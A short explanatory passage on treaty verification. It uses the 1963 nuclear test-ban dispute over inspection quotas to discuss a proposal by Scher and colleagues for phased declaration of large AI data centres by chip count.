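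Negotiators can also deadlock over numbers. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the American government wanted seven. War on the Rocks points out that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes.

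Scher and colleagues cite that treaty as a precedent for starting with what governments can verify. Countries could declare the data centres with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, and the smaller ones later. The drafters worry that the delay would give a government time to hide its chips. But a treaty that covered only the largest data centres could start with facilities that both governments can already find.
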